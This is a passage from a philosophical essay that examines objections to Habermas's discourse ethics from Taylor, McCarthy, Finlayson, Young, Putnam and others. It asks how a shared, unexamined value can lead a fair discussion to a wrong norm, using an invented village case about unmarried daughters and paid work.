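Taylor's stronger objection concerns who belongs in the argument. People who reject universalism still accept that they must reason with somebody, and that a conclusion would be worthless if they failed to convince those people or merely manipulated them. A revolutionary may think he owes arguments to his comrades but not to the bourgeoisie, and a believer in supermen may think he owes them only to other supermen. Some defenders of animals want a norm to be acceptable to all sentient beings, including those that cannot argue. The revolutionary could follow all of Habermas's rules while arguing only with his comrades.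 According to Taylor, only substantive moral insight, about human good and people's commitments to one another, can settle who must be included.

Habermas's rule admits everyone who can speak and act, so he has an answer to the revolutionary. But the rule needs support, and it is doubtful that the presuppositions of argument provide enough. To correct their mistake about whom the rule covered, the citizens in the Athenian assembly had to see that a slave is a person whose reasons count, and that looks very much like the kind of insight Taylor has in mind. The mistake was also hard to correct because the people best placed to point it out were excluded from the assembly.

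### Justice among other goods

Taylor also doubts that justice should always take priority over other goods. People have to fit many competing goods into a lifetime, and he borrows Aristotle's word *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the skill of doing so. Injustices range from trivial to terrible, and questions about the good life range from small enrichments to whatever gives a life its meaning. Hardly anyone would cancel the one festival that still holds a village together because its seating plan was slightly unfair to latecomers, even if cancelling it were the only way to remove the unfairness. In politics, a community's effort to preserve its identity may conflict with the rights of individual members, and Taylor thinks nobody can say in advance which should give way.

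Habermas replies that his theory concerns the justification of norms, not their application. Several principles of justice may each be justified, and which one fits best can only be judged in the particular case. He also keeps the theory narrow on purpose, because he thinks only questions about what is equally good for all have answers that bind everyone. He compares the moral point of view to a sharp but narrow spotlight.

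This deals with conflicts between principles of justice. In the festival case, justice conflicts with a different kind of good, and Habermas holds that justice has priority. Taylor asks how anyone could establish, before looking at the competing goods, that it always does.

Taylor seems to be right about how people weigh things, but his view gives a group with a distorted value more room to act on it. The twelve could grant that fairness to daughters is a good and add that devotion matters more in their village. They could not reply this way if justice always came first, although somebody would still have to notice that the case raised a question of justice.

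### A distinction that belongs to one culture

Taylor's remaining criticism is of the distinction between the right and the good. He agrees that some core demands should be part of everyone's ethical outlook. But Aristotelians, followers of Thomas Aquinas, and people in many other cultures would not accept that people can determine what is right separately from what makes a human life go well. Taylor calls the distinction "internal to one historical view".

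A disagreement about how the modern world came about underlies this. Taylor calls a theory "acultural" if it explains modernity by a process any culture could go through, such as the growth of reason or an increasing ability to separate facts from values. A "cultural" theory describes the modern West as a new culture with its own understanding of persons and of good and bad. Taylor regards Habermas's theory as acultural, and DeSouza reports that Habermas accepted some version of the sociologist Max Weber's thesis that Western rationalism has universal significance.

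Taylor's preference for cultural theories invites the charge of relativism. *Modernity, crisis and critique* (Smith, 1992) explains that a cultural theorist lacks the standard outside all cultures by which an acultural theorist can judge them, and so finds it harder to say why the change from one culture to another might be a gain or a loss in rationality. But Taylor accepts that modern science has a validity that people have come to see, and he denies that his approach rules out moral judgment. He says we can reach a fair understanding of why the Aztecs practised human sacrifice and still conclude that it is good that the practice has ended.

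According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critical theorist Amy Allen makes a related charge, accusing Habermas of Eurocentrism because his argument for his two principles relies on a theory of modernization. If modernization is a learning process, as he holds, then the societies that have gone through it know something that others have yet to learn, which places Europe ahead. Building on work by Enrique Dussel, Gurminder Bhambra and others, Allen thinks this commits Habermas to a story of historical progress, despite his efforts to free critical theory from such stories.

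Her objection matters for shared errors because people who believe their society has learned more than others may treat all its remaining convictions as things it has learned. It does not follow that the convictions are false. Inoculation against smallpox began in particular places, and it works elsewhere too. But we know that because people elsewhere tried it and didn't get smallpox, and it is not obvious what the corresponding check would be for a moral principle. Habermas needs evidence that modern societies learned something, apart from the fact that they changed and approve of the result.

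Putnam, McCarthy and Kettner criticize Habermas's distinction between morality and ethics on his own terms, because they find values in his idea of a valid norm. Kettner adds that Habermas created his types of practical question by "terminological fiat" rather than discovering them in the nature of practical reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most critics reject the distinction, though Rainer Forst is a notable exception. One reason to want the distinction is that an atheist who lives among believers needs some way to say "this is how *you* live, and it does not bind me", which is harder if every moral claim is also a claim about the good life.

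Habermas accepts that the right and the good are connected. He speaks of a "hidden link" between justice and the common good, and describes solidarity, or people's concern for those whose lives are bound up with their own, as the other side of justice. On his account, morality grew out of these ties as people extended them to more and more others during modernization. He thinks this leaves the distinction between the right and the good intact.

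This may be Habermas's best reply to Taylor, since people in every society depend on one another and solidarity is not a peculiarly Western good. But people can feel solidarity with their own village and none with the next. Habermas needs solidarity that extends to strangers, which is much less common. To explain why everyone should extend it that far, he has to appeal either to the theory of modernization, which Allen disputes, or to an idea of human dignity like the one Taylor describes.

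### Partial and possibly right

Taylor's arguments give good reason to think that the procedure is not neutral among views of the good. One such view holds that a few superior people should decide for everyone else, and the procedure rules it out before the discussion begins. But a procedure can favor some views and still be right. A court that presumes innocence does not treat the accuser and the accused alike, and few people trust its verdicts less for that. If all human beings do have equal dignity, a test that assumes so is better than one that leaves the matter open. Taylor himself admits that he feels drawn to the demand for universal acceptance, and he doesn't suggest that anyone should resist it.

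He also moves rather quickly from why we care about the procedure to how we decide questions within it. A football referee can rule on an offside without knowing why people love football. In the same way, participants might settle a norm about school fees without mentioning human dignity, even if dignity is why they argue. To that extent, (a) still holds. It fails when they have to decide who belongs in the argument, because that depends on why they argue.

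The procedure is least able to test the values it assumes. Anyone who relies on the result of a free and equal argument already thinks that free and equal assent matters a great deal. Suppose, as the twelve might well suspect, that modern people overrate individual consent. They could hold any number of well-run discussions without discovering the error, because they would accept each outcome on the grounds that everyone had consented to it. Critics would have to examine the value some other way.

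### How to criticize a hypergood

Taylor faces this difficulty too. If people judge everything else by a hypergood, it is hard to see what they could judge the hypergood by. They may also hold it only because it suited somebody else, as when masters teach servants that obedience is the highest virtue. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor allows that even a modern value such as our reluctance to inflict pain may have some "sinister" causes, if the French philosopher Michel Foucault is right about them.

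Taylor distinguishes two kinds of argument. An apodeictic argument, or strict proof, uses facts or principles that an opponent cannot reject to prove him wrong. It is useless against someone who clearly and wholeheartedly holds a different first principle. An *ad hominem* argument, in Taylor's sense, starts from something the opponent already accepts and involves no personal attack. Even the Nazis, he observes, did not openly reject the ban on murder. They claimed that their victims were not really human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. We can refute these excuses without proving that murder is wrong.

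An argument that begins from what people already believe seems likely to leave their shared prejudices unchallenged. Taylor knows this objection, and notes that utilitarians proudly claim that only they can criticize a whole society's intuitions. In response, he compares two views by examining the transition from one to the other and asking whether it was a gain. He describes three ways to show that it was.

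Sometimes the new view explains difficulties that troubled people who held the old one. Aristotelians believed that nothing moves without a mover, and could not explain what keeps pushing a cannonball once it has left the cannon. Theories of inertia removed the puzzle and showed why the Aristotelians had got stuck, because on these theories steady motion needs no explanation.

In other cases, people who held the old view had noticed no problem with it but had to acknowledge something their own standards left out. Science before Galileo sought humanity's proper place in a meaningful order, not control over nature. Its defenders still could not dismiss the new science's practical success forever, because everyone knows that being able to find your way around and get things done is one kind of understanding.

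Taylor finds the same pattern in attitudes to punishment. Foucault opens a book with the torture and execution of a parricide in the middle of the eighteenth century. Taylor says that people of that time thought pain mattered, but also thought that so horrible a crime required a horrible punishment to restore the order of things. Once people stopped believing in such a cosmic order, a concern about suffering that had always been there no longer had to give way to it.

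Finally, we can sometimes see that a person changed their view by correcting an error, without measuring both views against a common standard. Imagine that one of the daughters realises she has called her wish for work a mood because she was afraid to take it seriously. She has no formula for weighing work against devotion, but she trusts her later view because she reached it by correcting that error.

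A critic could use all of these against the twelve. If a daughter becomes too exhausted to nurse well, devotion gives the family a reason to let her rest, and they may begin to doubt that devotion requires a single carer. Her parents presumably want her to be happy, and may set this wish aside only because they believe a household must reflect some higher order. If they lost that belief, they would give her happiness more weight.

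Taylor admits this won't always work. Some cultures may differ so much that their disputes are "inarbitrable", so that no argument could settle them. It is also hard to decide which changes remove an error. Suppose the daughter moves to the city, her colleagues laugh whenever she calls her parents, and within a year she finds devotion childish. She, too, may say that she has lost an illusion. Taylor requires that the change make sense as a gain in only one direction, but her family and her colleagues will probably disagree about which direction that is. So a value that everyone in a group shares can affect whether the group sees giving it up as progress.

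Blattberg (2007), in *What's Wrong with Hypergoods*, mentions the philosopher Neil Levy's objection that arguments of this kind have no rational value because they cannot cope with people who refuse to listen. Blattberg thinks Taylor could reply that people who utterly refuse to converse are by definition less rational. That may be right, but it does not help with the twelve, because they are willing to listen and nobody is telling them anything they don't already believe.

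Blattberg's own view may be more useful here. He thinks hypergoods resemble works of art more than interpretations of goods people already have. Creating one does some violence to other goods, so from a strictly ethical standpoint there is always something wrong with it, even if it enriches people's lives in the long run. If he is right, a critic can investigate what the hypergood pushed aside, even where everyone is content. In the village of the twelve, this might include the daughter's pride in a craft, her friendships at work, and the care her brothers could have given their parents. A list of these losses would not prove that devotion wasn't worth them, but the twelve have never made one.

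### Agreement from different starting points

Taylor's more ambitious hope was that people from different cultures might develop a common language in which they could understand one another without distortion. He took this idea from Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher who wrote of a "fusion of horizons". A value horizon is the background of shared values against which the members of a culture see what matters. The further apart two horizons are, the harder they are to fuse, and people need rules to live by in the meantime.

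By the mid-1990s Taylor was exploring a more modest goal, an overlapping consensus, which he took from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In such a consensus, people agree on certain norms but not necessarily on the reasons for them, which each person draws from his own horizon. This suited Taylor because he wanted universal norms but did not think any culture could supply the one correct justification for them.

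Taylor warns that such a consensus might not use the language of rights. Many societies have thought it good to guarantee their members certain protections, but the Western idea of a right also includes a picture of society that gives great weight to individual freedom and consent. A Theravada Buddhist who is trying to become selfless may find it strange to try to maximize a person's freedom and self-control. Taylor describes a reform movement in Thailand that is rethinking both Buddhist philosophy and the Western language of rights to reconcile rights with loving kindness and compassion. Its members might reject torture because it is incompatible with compassion, while a Western liberal rejects it as an attack on human dignity.

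(U) requires more than an overlapping consensus, since it calls for reasons that carry weight from everyone's perspective. Habermas could object that such a consensus looks like a lucky coincidence and would break up if one party lost its own reason for agreeing. But it has an advantage when the worry is hidden value convergence, because if a Buddhist, a Thomist and a liberal reach the same norm from different hypergoods, no single hypergood explains their agreement.

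The overlap between their horizons could still include a prejudice. Christian, Muslim and Confucian scholars of the fifteenth century could probably have agreed, each from his own texts, that a wife should obey her husband. Taylor starts from the intuition, which "we all seem to share", that certain protections are uniquely important, and asks people to agree on the boundaries of those protections. But mostly scholars and elders have spoken for a tradition, and the daughters in the invented case would not have been among them.

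## Deciding which interests count

Daughters took part in the meeting of the twelve, but none of them mentioned wanting work of her own. To apply the universalization principle, (U), participants must judge whether everyone could freely accept what a norm does to each person's interests, so they must first know what those interests are. Habermas accepts this. Finlayson's *Does Hegel's Critique of Kant's Moral Theory Apply to Discourse Ethics?* quotes him as saying that practical discourse depends on "contingent content" that people bring to it from outside.

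The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel made a similar point about Kant's test. Kant imagines a man who wonders whether he may keep a deposit that nobody has recorded. If everyone kept such deposits, nobody would make any, so Kant concludes that the rule destroys itself. Hegel replies that a world without property, and so without deposits, involves no contradiction, and that Kant found one only because he assumed there ought to be property. Finlayson considers this a poor example, since a man who keeps a deposit relies on the trust that would vanish if everyone did the same. But he agrees with Hegel that a test of form alone leaves too much open. Habermas's test takes its content from people's interests, and the participants have usually formed a view of those interests long before the discussion begins.

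### From a want to a need

In his 1983 essay on discourse ethics, Habermas held that people interpret their needs in light of cultural values. Because they share those values with others, nobody can revise them alone, and the interpretations have to remain open to revision in discourse. In his introduction to the English edition, Thomas McCarthy describes participants "whose needs and interests are themselves open to discussion and transformation". He contrasts them with the parties to a social contract, who arrive with ends they have already chosen.

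Most interpretation happens before any discussion. Suppose one of the daughters slows down every time she passes a joiner's workshop on her way to market. At first she only feels a pull, which could be boredom, envy of the people inside, a wish for money, or a wish to make things. She works out which it is with the words she has, and people in her village call this feeling restlessness and expect it to go away. In a village where women have trades, a girl with the same feeling might conclude that she wants to learn one.

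She also has to decide what to think of the wish. Her neighbours consider a longing for work industrious in a son and selfish in a daughter. If she agrees with them, she will see the wish as a reason to improve her character rather than to look for a job. She is then unlikely to mention it at the meeting, because people don't usually argue from desires they think are selfish. When the twelve weigh the norm's effects on everyone, they may be perfectly fair to every interest they have heard about without considering any wish like hers.

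Every society has to decide which wants count. People sometimes want to humiliate a rival or to live without hearing criticism, and few of us think their disappointment should count against a norm. A value horizon that helps people distinguish needs from vices is therefore useful. But it can also lead them to draw the distinction in the wrong place, and Habermas's rules for argument don't reveal the mistake.

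The remedy depends on why the daughter didn't voice the wish. If she thinks she needs work but is afraid to tell her father, the twelve could find out with an anonymous questionnaire. If she thinks the wish is a vice, she will leave the questionnaire blank, and somebody would first have to persuade her that it isn't one. If she has never felt the wish at all, asking her what she wants won't reveal it.

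### What makes an interest generalizable

Even an interest that someone voices may not count. For Habermas, valid norms serve generalizable (or "universalizable") interests, which everyone affected could accept as a reason for a common norm. Finlayson (2000) writes in *What are 'universalizable interests'?* that the concept was still opaque after nearly two decades of debate. He stipulates that an interest is a reason to want something, and loosely bases the idea of a reason on that of a need.

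On this definition, people can have an interest in something they don't want. A man with a treatable infection has a reason to want an antibiotic even if he has never heard of one. Similarly, the daughter may have an interest in paid work without wanting it, although the twelve would dispute that she has any reason to want it.

Finlayson thinks the real confusion is about the word "universalizable". (U) could mean that everyone must have *some* interest in the general observance of a norm, though not necessarily the same one. One English translation encourages this reading by referring to "each person's particular interests", but Finlayson points out that the German has only "the interests of each". He imagines a farming cooperative of atheist vegetarians and religious believers who eat meat but not pork. They all agree that it is wrong to eat pork. On this reading, the norm would be valid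 even though neither group can convince the other of its reasons. Habermas cannot accept that, because he wants (U) to distinguish agreement based on good reasons from agreement that happens to suit everyone.

(U) could also mean that everyone must have one and the same interest in the norm. Finlayson finds plenty of evidence that Habermas intends this. Habermas equates generalizable interests with "the common interest", and he says that participants eventually discard particular values because they cannot reach a consensus on them. The interest in breathing clean air, for example, meets this condition, since everyone has it and it hardly makes sense to want clean air only for oneself.

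A norm is plausibly valid if everyone freely accepts it because of an identical interest that they know they share. But (U) also makes this a necessary condition, and critics including McCarthy, Benhabib, Albrecht Wellmer and Maeve Cooke object that very few norms could meet it. For example, I have an interest in caring for my children and you have one in caring for yours, but other people don't need to have an interest in my being the one who cares for mine. So a norm that protects parents' care for their own children would rest on many different interests instead of a single common one. *What are 'universalizable interests'?* reports that many commentators have concluded that discourse ethics fails as a theory of moral norms and succeeds only as a theory of democratic legitimacy.

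Habermas knew about the problem but did not find it pressing. Finlayson thinks he should have, since a theory meant to clarify our moral intuitions should not make justified norms so scarce. The strict reading also demands more of moral agreement than Habermas demands of agreement about facts. Suppose you believe it is midday because you hear a clock strike. I can't hear it, but I see on my watch that it is midday. We can agree about the time for good reasons because I can recognise your reason without having it myself.

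Finlayson suggests a version of (U) between the two readings. It would exclude a chance overlap of interests, like the one about pork, but include interests that everyone can recognise in one another even though their objects differ, such as each parent's interest in his or her own children. This answers much of the charge that almost no norm could satisfy (U). But particular attachments could then help to justify norms, so Habermas would have to revise his sharp distinction between norms and values.

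Under the strict reading, the twelve could listen carefully to a daughter who wants to be a joiner and still set her wish aside, because nobody else has an interest in *her* becoming one. Under the intermediate version, they could recognise that each person has a reason to want some say over the work that fills their days. But recognising someone's reason depends on what one already understands. I can recognise your reason for believing it is midday, for example, only because I know what a striking clock means. Similarly, the twelve would have to understand that work can matter to a daughter, and their shared values may prevent them from doing so.

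### Agreement in values before agreement on interests

McCarthy turned this difficulty into an argument against (U) in an essay on practical discourse, reprinted in his book *Ideals and Illusions* (1991). It runs roughly as follows:

- (1) To apply (U), participants must judge how a norm affects each person's interests.
- (2) They can do so only if they know what those interests are and how much each one matters.
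- (3) People interpret and weigh interests in the light of their values.
- (4) So people whose values differ may disagree about what is equally in everyone's interest, even if they are all impartial and well informed.
- (5) Agreement on a common interest therefore already needs some agreement in values.

A norm might require all shops to close one day a week. A believer thinks it protects worship, a shop assistant thinks it costs her a day's pay, and a father hopes to see more of his children. As Habermas requires, each sincerely asks whether the norm is "in the equal interest of all". To answer, they must decide whether missing worship is a grave loss or an inconvenience, and any standard they use already depends on what they think of worship.

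Georgia Warnke goes further. *So is There a Place for Morality?* (Faucette, 2000) summarises her view that it is a mistake to separate moral questions from ethical ones and expect everybody to agree about the moral ones. On her view, a moral dilemma can have several valid interpretations, none of them complete. People who accept that their own beliefs are only one such interpretation can learn from the others and find some common ground. Faucette replies that some decisions have such serious consequences that we have to agree on what is right. That may be true, but the need for agreement doesn't show that (U) can provide it.

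Finlayson's example of the clock gives Habermas a better reply. Participants don't need to share a value to recognise an interest that depends on it. An atheist who sees no point in prayer can understand that a believer has a reason to want a free day for it. This weakens (5), since it requires only that people regard one another's reasons *as* reasons. But they still have to weigh those reasons. If the atheist treats worship as a hobby and gives it the same weight as football practice, the believer will say that the atheist hasn't understood.

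A related dispute is whether a moral test should rely on interests at all. Habermas never carried out the derivation of (U) that he proposed in 1983. Finlayson notes that its second premise, about what it is to justify a norm, brings in culturally specific assumptions about the moral relevance of needs and interests. Someone who believes that people must obey divine commands, however much this harms their interests, would reject those assumptions. Joseph Heath objects that (U) treats interests as a foundation for moral validity, which conflicts with Habermas's idea that people justify norms through dialogue. *In Defence of the Universalization Principle in Discourse Ethics* (Abizadeh 2005) defends (U) against Heath. One possible answer to Heath is that interests are not a foundation if participants may revise them during the argument. That seems right to me, but it helps less against McCarthy,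 because participants use their values to make the revisions.

McCarthy was mainly concerned with modern pluralist societies, whose members hold very different values. If he is right, they may often fail to reach any verdict under (U). The twelve, by contrast, satisfy (5) completely, so they quickly agree on what is in everyone's interest, and any mistake in the value they share carries over into their answer.

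### Adaptive preferences

People may also stop wanting what they cannot have. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to the available options through a process the person neither notices nor controls. This excludes the preferences of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want little, and those of someone who tries two ways of life and learns which suits her. One sign of adaptation is that the preference changes back when the options do. If a factory began to hire unmarried women and half the village's daughters then wanted jobs, their earlier indifference would look adaptive.

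The economist Amartya Sen uses such cases to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing. He cites a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were often among the most deprived people in India. Yet hardly any of the widows surveyed described their health as bad or indifferent, while nearly half of the widowers did. Suppose these widows and widowers had met under Habermas's rules to decide who should receive scarce medicine. The widows could have spoken freely and sincerely, and most of the medicine might still have gone to the men.

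The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes similar cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One woman she met in India did heavy work at a brick kiln for less pay than the men, and didn't see this as a reason to complain. Nussbaum doesn't think all adaptation is bad. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off without it. To separate harmless adaptation from the kind that hides an injustice, she needs a standard other than what people want. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be, such as having bodily health and the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others.

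Habermas cannot simply add such a list to (U) because, as McCarthy points out, he leaves all concrete moral judgments to the participants and therefore criticises Rawls for deriving principles of justice on their behalf. But a participant could read Nussbaum's list aloud to the twelve, and a daughter might then wonder why she had never wanted a job. The others might also reply that the list comes from people who value employment too much.

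They would have a point if Nussbaum's reader assumed that every contented daughter had adapted. Some daughters may have tried paid work, disliked it, and chosen to look after their parents. If an outsider ignores what they say because he has decided that their preferences are adaptive, he excludes their interests from the discussion, just as their neighbours might. If he suspects that a daughter has adapted, he has a reason to ask her what she has tried and what she could have chosen, but he isn't entitled to answer for her.

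### Hermeneutical injustice

Sometimes people know that something is wrong but cannot say what. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker takes an example from a memoir by the American feminist Susan Brownmiller. Carmita Wood worked for eight years in the department of nuclear physics at Cornell University. A professor repeatedly brushed against her, and once he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started taking the stairs and developed pains in her back and neck. She resigned after failing to get a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. Wood didn't know how to explain it, so she said her reasons were personal, and the authorities rejected her claim.

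This was in the mid-1970s, before people used the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls what happened to Wood a hermeneutical injustice. People suffer one when they cannot make sense of an important part of their experience, or cannot make others understand it, because their group has had too little say in forming shared concepts. Women had less influence than men in law, politics, journalism and the universities, and men in those professions had little reason to look for a word for what Wood went through. The professor didn't have the concept either, but he didn't need it. Fricker contrasts such cases with bad luck, such as having an illness that medicine cannot yet diagnose.

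Wood's department could have met to discuss a norm that staff should take friendly attention from colleagues in good humour, with Wood free to attend, question anything and express any need. But if she had said that the attention upset her, her colleagues would probably have called it flirting and concluded that she was too sensitive. They might then have weighed one sensitive person's embarrassment against a relaxed atmosphere for everyone and found the norm acceptable.

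Wood could have described what the professor did without a special term, but a list of incidents may not have been enough. Before the term existed, each woman could easily think she had a private problem with a particular man. The term allowed people to see that many women had been through the same thing, and that the men who did it were at fault. Shame probably kept Wood silent too, and that would be internal coercion even on the narrow reading.

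Unlike someone with an adaptive preference, Wood never stopped wanting the behaviour to end. She took the stairs, asked for a transfer and finally gave up her job. A colleague who noticed this could have suspected that something was wrong without knowing the word for it. A daughter who has lost interest in work may show no such signs.

### How people find new interpretations

The rest of Wood's story supports Habermas. She approached Lin Farley, who was teaching a course at Cornell about women and work. When the women in Farley's circle compared experiences, they found that each had a similar story. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for what they had experienced. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", among other names, before somebody proposed "harassment". So by talking to one another, people can arrive at an interpretation of their needs that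 none of them had before.

According to White (1995), in *The Cambridge Companion to Habermas*, Habermas sees signs of resistance in social movements of this kind, which have emerged since the 1960s and are concerned less with how a society distributes its wealth than with how people live. Feminists, for example, reject identities that others have defined for them. But he regards such a movement as progressive only to the extent that it can express its concerns in universal terms. The women at Cornell could do that easily, since nobody should have to put up with sexual advances to keep a job.

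Their conversation was not quite a discourse in Habermas's sense, however, because it did not start with a disputed claim. They told one another what had happened, in a group where no one was likely to laugh, and the claim came later. Healy (2011), in *Situated Cosmopolitanism, and the Conditions of Its Possibility*, criticises Habermas for relying too heavily on argument and for treating participants as if they could trade places. He uses Benhabib's distinction between the "generalized other", whom we regard as a rational being with the same rights and duties as ourselves, and the "concrete other", who has her own history, identity and emotions. If we attend only to what people have in common, we miss what someone with a different life could tell us.

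As Finlayson explains, Habermas does ask participants to imagine other people's needs from those people's own standpoint. This helps if the others understand their needs correctly. A brother who imagines his sister's standpoint perfectly will conclude that her wish for work is a passing mood, because she thinks so herself. Someone who imagines it less faithfully, but finds it odd that she always slows down at the workshop, might help her more.

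The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose argument Healy discusses, doubts that anyone can adopt another person's perspective, because people's lives have been too different. She thinks trying can do harm, since people who believe they have succeeded stop noticing the differences. The philosopher Lorenzo Simpson worries that too much emphasis on difference will persuade people that they can never understand each other. He recommends a dialogue in which each side tries to learn how the other understands her own actions, and each may raise critical questions about the other's position. This way, people may come to see their own values as one possibility among several. Healy adds that they should look for the strongest case for an unfamiliar view and proceed as if they could learn from it.

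This requires much more of the twelve than letting everyone speak. They would have to listen to a daughter before she knew what her point was, and if she called her wish silly, somebody would have to ask why she kept having it. The parents might then realise that their own sisters had given up something important to nurse the grandparents, which would be painful to admit. Simpson's dialogue is between people with different outlooks, so the twelve would also need someone who saw things differently, and they might have to look outside the village.

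A new interpretation is not always an improvement, either. A recruiter for a cotton mill might convince the daughters that working fourteen hours a day at a loom would satisfy their need for independence. They would have to ask him the same questions they ask their fathers, such as who benefits if they believe what they are told.

### The daughters case, worked twice

We can compare two meetings of the same twelve people, held under the same rules, that differ only in what the twelve count as an interest. The norm is still that an unmarried daughter must give up paid work to care for her parents. We assume that in both meetings the brothers could share the nursing and the parents would be almost as well looked after.

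| Who is affected | If the wish for work is a mood | If the wish for work is an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Good care and company | Good care and company |
| Household | One wage less | One wage less |
| Daughter | Often tired | Often tired, with no trade, no earnings of her own and little chance of going back |
| Brothers | Free to work | Free to work, while their sister is not |

In the first meeting, the twelve compare the parents' gain with a lost wage and a tired daughter. Since they rank devotion above everything, these losses look small. Nobody asks whether the brothers could help, because there seems to be no serious loss to prevent. Everyone accepts the consequences for everyone's interests, and the norm passes (U).

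In the second meeting, a daughter mentions the workshop, and another admits that she stops there too. After some discussion, the twelve agree that a daughter has a reason to want work of her own, as a son does. They still think that parents' care matters more than anyone's career. But when they reconsider the consequences, they see that under the norm a daughter would give up most of her working life to make her parents slightly better off than if the children took turns. She now has a good reason to refuse. Since (U) requires that everyone could freely accept the consequences, the norm fails. The twelve might instead propose that all the children share responsibility for their parents.

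The result would not always change. If a daughter had no brothers, no nurse was available, and her parents would otherwise be left alone, she might still accept the norm, knowing what she would lose.

The outcome also depends on how the twelve describe her interest. Suppose they use the strict reading of (U), and her father says that only she wants to be a joiner, whereas everyone in the room wants old people to have proper care. The twelve could then set her wish aside as particular and pass the norm again, even though she had spoken. On Finlayson's intermediate version, she could reply that each of them has a reason to want a say in how they spend their working life. She could also point out that her father's wish to be nursed by her, and not by his sons, is as particular as her wish to be a joiner.

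## Judging an agreement that rests on unexamined shared values

The twelve followed the same rules at both meetings, yet they accepted the norm for unmarried daughters at the first and rejected it at the second. If the second verdict was right, the first was a mistake that none of Habermas's rules prevented. This suggests a general objection to his test:

- (1) A group in discourse rejects a norm only if some participant offers a reason against it.
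- (2) People's values affect what they recognise as a reason.
- (3) All the participants may share a distorted value that hides a decisive reason against a norm from them.
- (4) They can share this value without breaking any rule of discourse.
- (5) A norm is wrong if there is a decisive reason against it, even if no participant recognises that reason.
- (6) Therefore, participants can keep every rule of discourse and still agree on a wrong norm.

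For the twelve, the decisive reason would be that a daughter loses far more from the norm than her parents gain, which came up only at the second meeting. Because such mistakes are possible, free agreement does not guarantee that a norm is valid. This does not mean that people who agree are usually wrong.

Premise (1) is hard to dispute, because a discourse has no judges other than its participants. Defenders of Habermas can deny (4) by saying that people with such a value were never free. They can also deny that the people who matter could all share the distortion, as (3) supposes, by saying that only agreement that survives every future objection and every new participant counts. They can try to make (2) irrelevant by saying that the test applies to norms and not to values. Anyone who thinks ideal agreement is what makes a norm right will reject (5), at least for ideal participants, since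 a reason that none of them could recognise would not be a reason.

### Agreement in an unequal society

In *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (2014; first published in English in 2001), Young invents a dialogue between a deliberative democrat and an activist who both want a more just society. The deliberative democrat thinks citizens should argue with their opponents until they find a policy everyone can accept. The activist prefers marches, boycotts and sit-ins because he thinks discussions in an unequal society usually favour the powerful.

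The activist has four complaints, and Young thinks the democrat can answer the early ones more easily. When he complains that powerful people deliberate behind closed doors, she offers to join his protest. When he complains that public hearings attract mainly people with time, money and connections, she proposes ways to bring in others. He then objects that even an inclusive body has to take existing institutions for granted. For example, a county might invite welfare recipients to help run a programme but give them no power over who qualifies or how much money there is. Young thinks the democrat can meet this complaint only by setting up forums away from official policymaking, where people can question the institutions themselves.

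Even there, the activist remains suspicious, because the participants may all think in the same terms. Every society has stories, expert opinions and values that people draw on when they discuss its problems. Young, following the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, calls such a set of ideas hegemonic if most people think in its terms whatever their position in society. People may then accept one another's premises and reasons without noticing that the premises conceal an injustice.

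One of her examples is poverty. Americans argue fiercely about whether poor people, their families or the schools are to blame, but nearly all assume that people are poor because they lack the skills employers want. Whoever wins the argument, the remedy is to make poor people more employable. Another is the debate over greenhouse gases. Governments disagreed about who should cut emissions and by how much, but assumed that a developed economy must burn a great deal of fossil fuel and that a good life includes air conditioning and a car for every family.

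Most people in these examples share the premise, but not everyone does. Young mentions that environmentalists at the margins questioned the assumptions about fossil fuel, and many governments have since made plans to phase it out. So there were people who could have objected, though they may have been absent from the discussion or not taken seriously. This makes (3) easier to believe of a particular meeting than of a whole society.

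Young complains that most theorists of deliberation have no account of how shared ideas can mislead people in this way. She makes an exception for James Bohman, who considers this effect of inequality the most insidious because participants are least likely to notice it. As a partial check, he proposes asking whether disadvantaged groups can get a *new* problem discussed as well as give their opinions on problems others have raised.

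### Cruelty that people fail to see

A shared mistake can have causes other than unequal power. Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, imagines a father who teases his child until the child cries. The father denies that the tears are serious and says, "He has to learn to take it." He may be obtuse, or he may have a streak of sadism. Putnam then supposes that a large part of the community is just as obtuse. These people are decent in most other ways and love rational argument. They are fascinated by the question of whether the teasing is cruel and discuss it endlessly, listening patiently and never trying to manipulate each other. Putnam sees no reason why the father and those like him must ever understand what is wrong.

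Putnam compares this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of whether someone is really in love or only pretending. Some people judge such things better than others because they have more *Menschenkenntnis*, or understanding of people. They rely on evidence that they cannot fully state, so they may be right and still convince no one. Putnam thinks that recognising cruelty takes a similar skill, which he calls moral perception and does not regard as a mysterious sixth sense. It is the ability to see that a child is suffering needlessly and not "learning to take it", or that a guest is refreshingly spontaneous and not impertinent.

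Putnam's story ends without a consensus, so it is not yet a case of hidden value convergence. As long as the community disagrees about whether the teasing is cruel, neither a norm that permits it nor one that forbids it can pass the universalization principle, (U). The test therefore fails to recognise the norm against teasing, which most readers would think valid. A natural extension of the story, which Putnam does not make, produces a false agreement by supposing that every participant is as obtuse as the father. If some people can keep all the rules and never see the cruelty, it is hard to say which rule would prevent everyone from missing it.

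The child is affected too, and might be expected to object. Putnam discusses a similar point, a complaint he remembers from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard that discourse ethics excludes people who cannot express themselves well. If the complaint is that articulate people might agree among themselves to exploit the rest, Putnam thinks it is unfair, because everyone affected belongs to the group and exploiting some of its members would be manipulation. He recalls William James's demand that we listen to "the cries of the wounded", since one doesn't need to be articulate to cry out. But well-meaning articulate people may hear the cries and systematically misinterpret them in their own interest. They could then all agree, and a small child would not know how to correct them.

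Young traces such mistakes to unequal power, and her examples mostly involve values that people hold because of it. Putnam allows that people may simply lack insight, as in his examples of people who overlook something that matters.

### The dilemma

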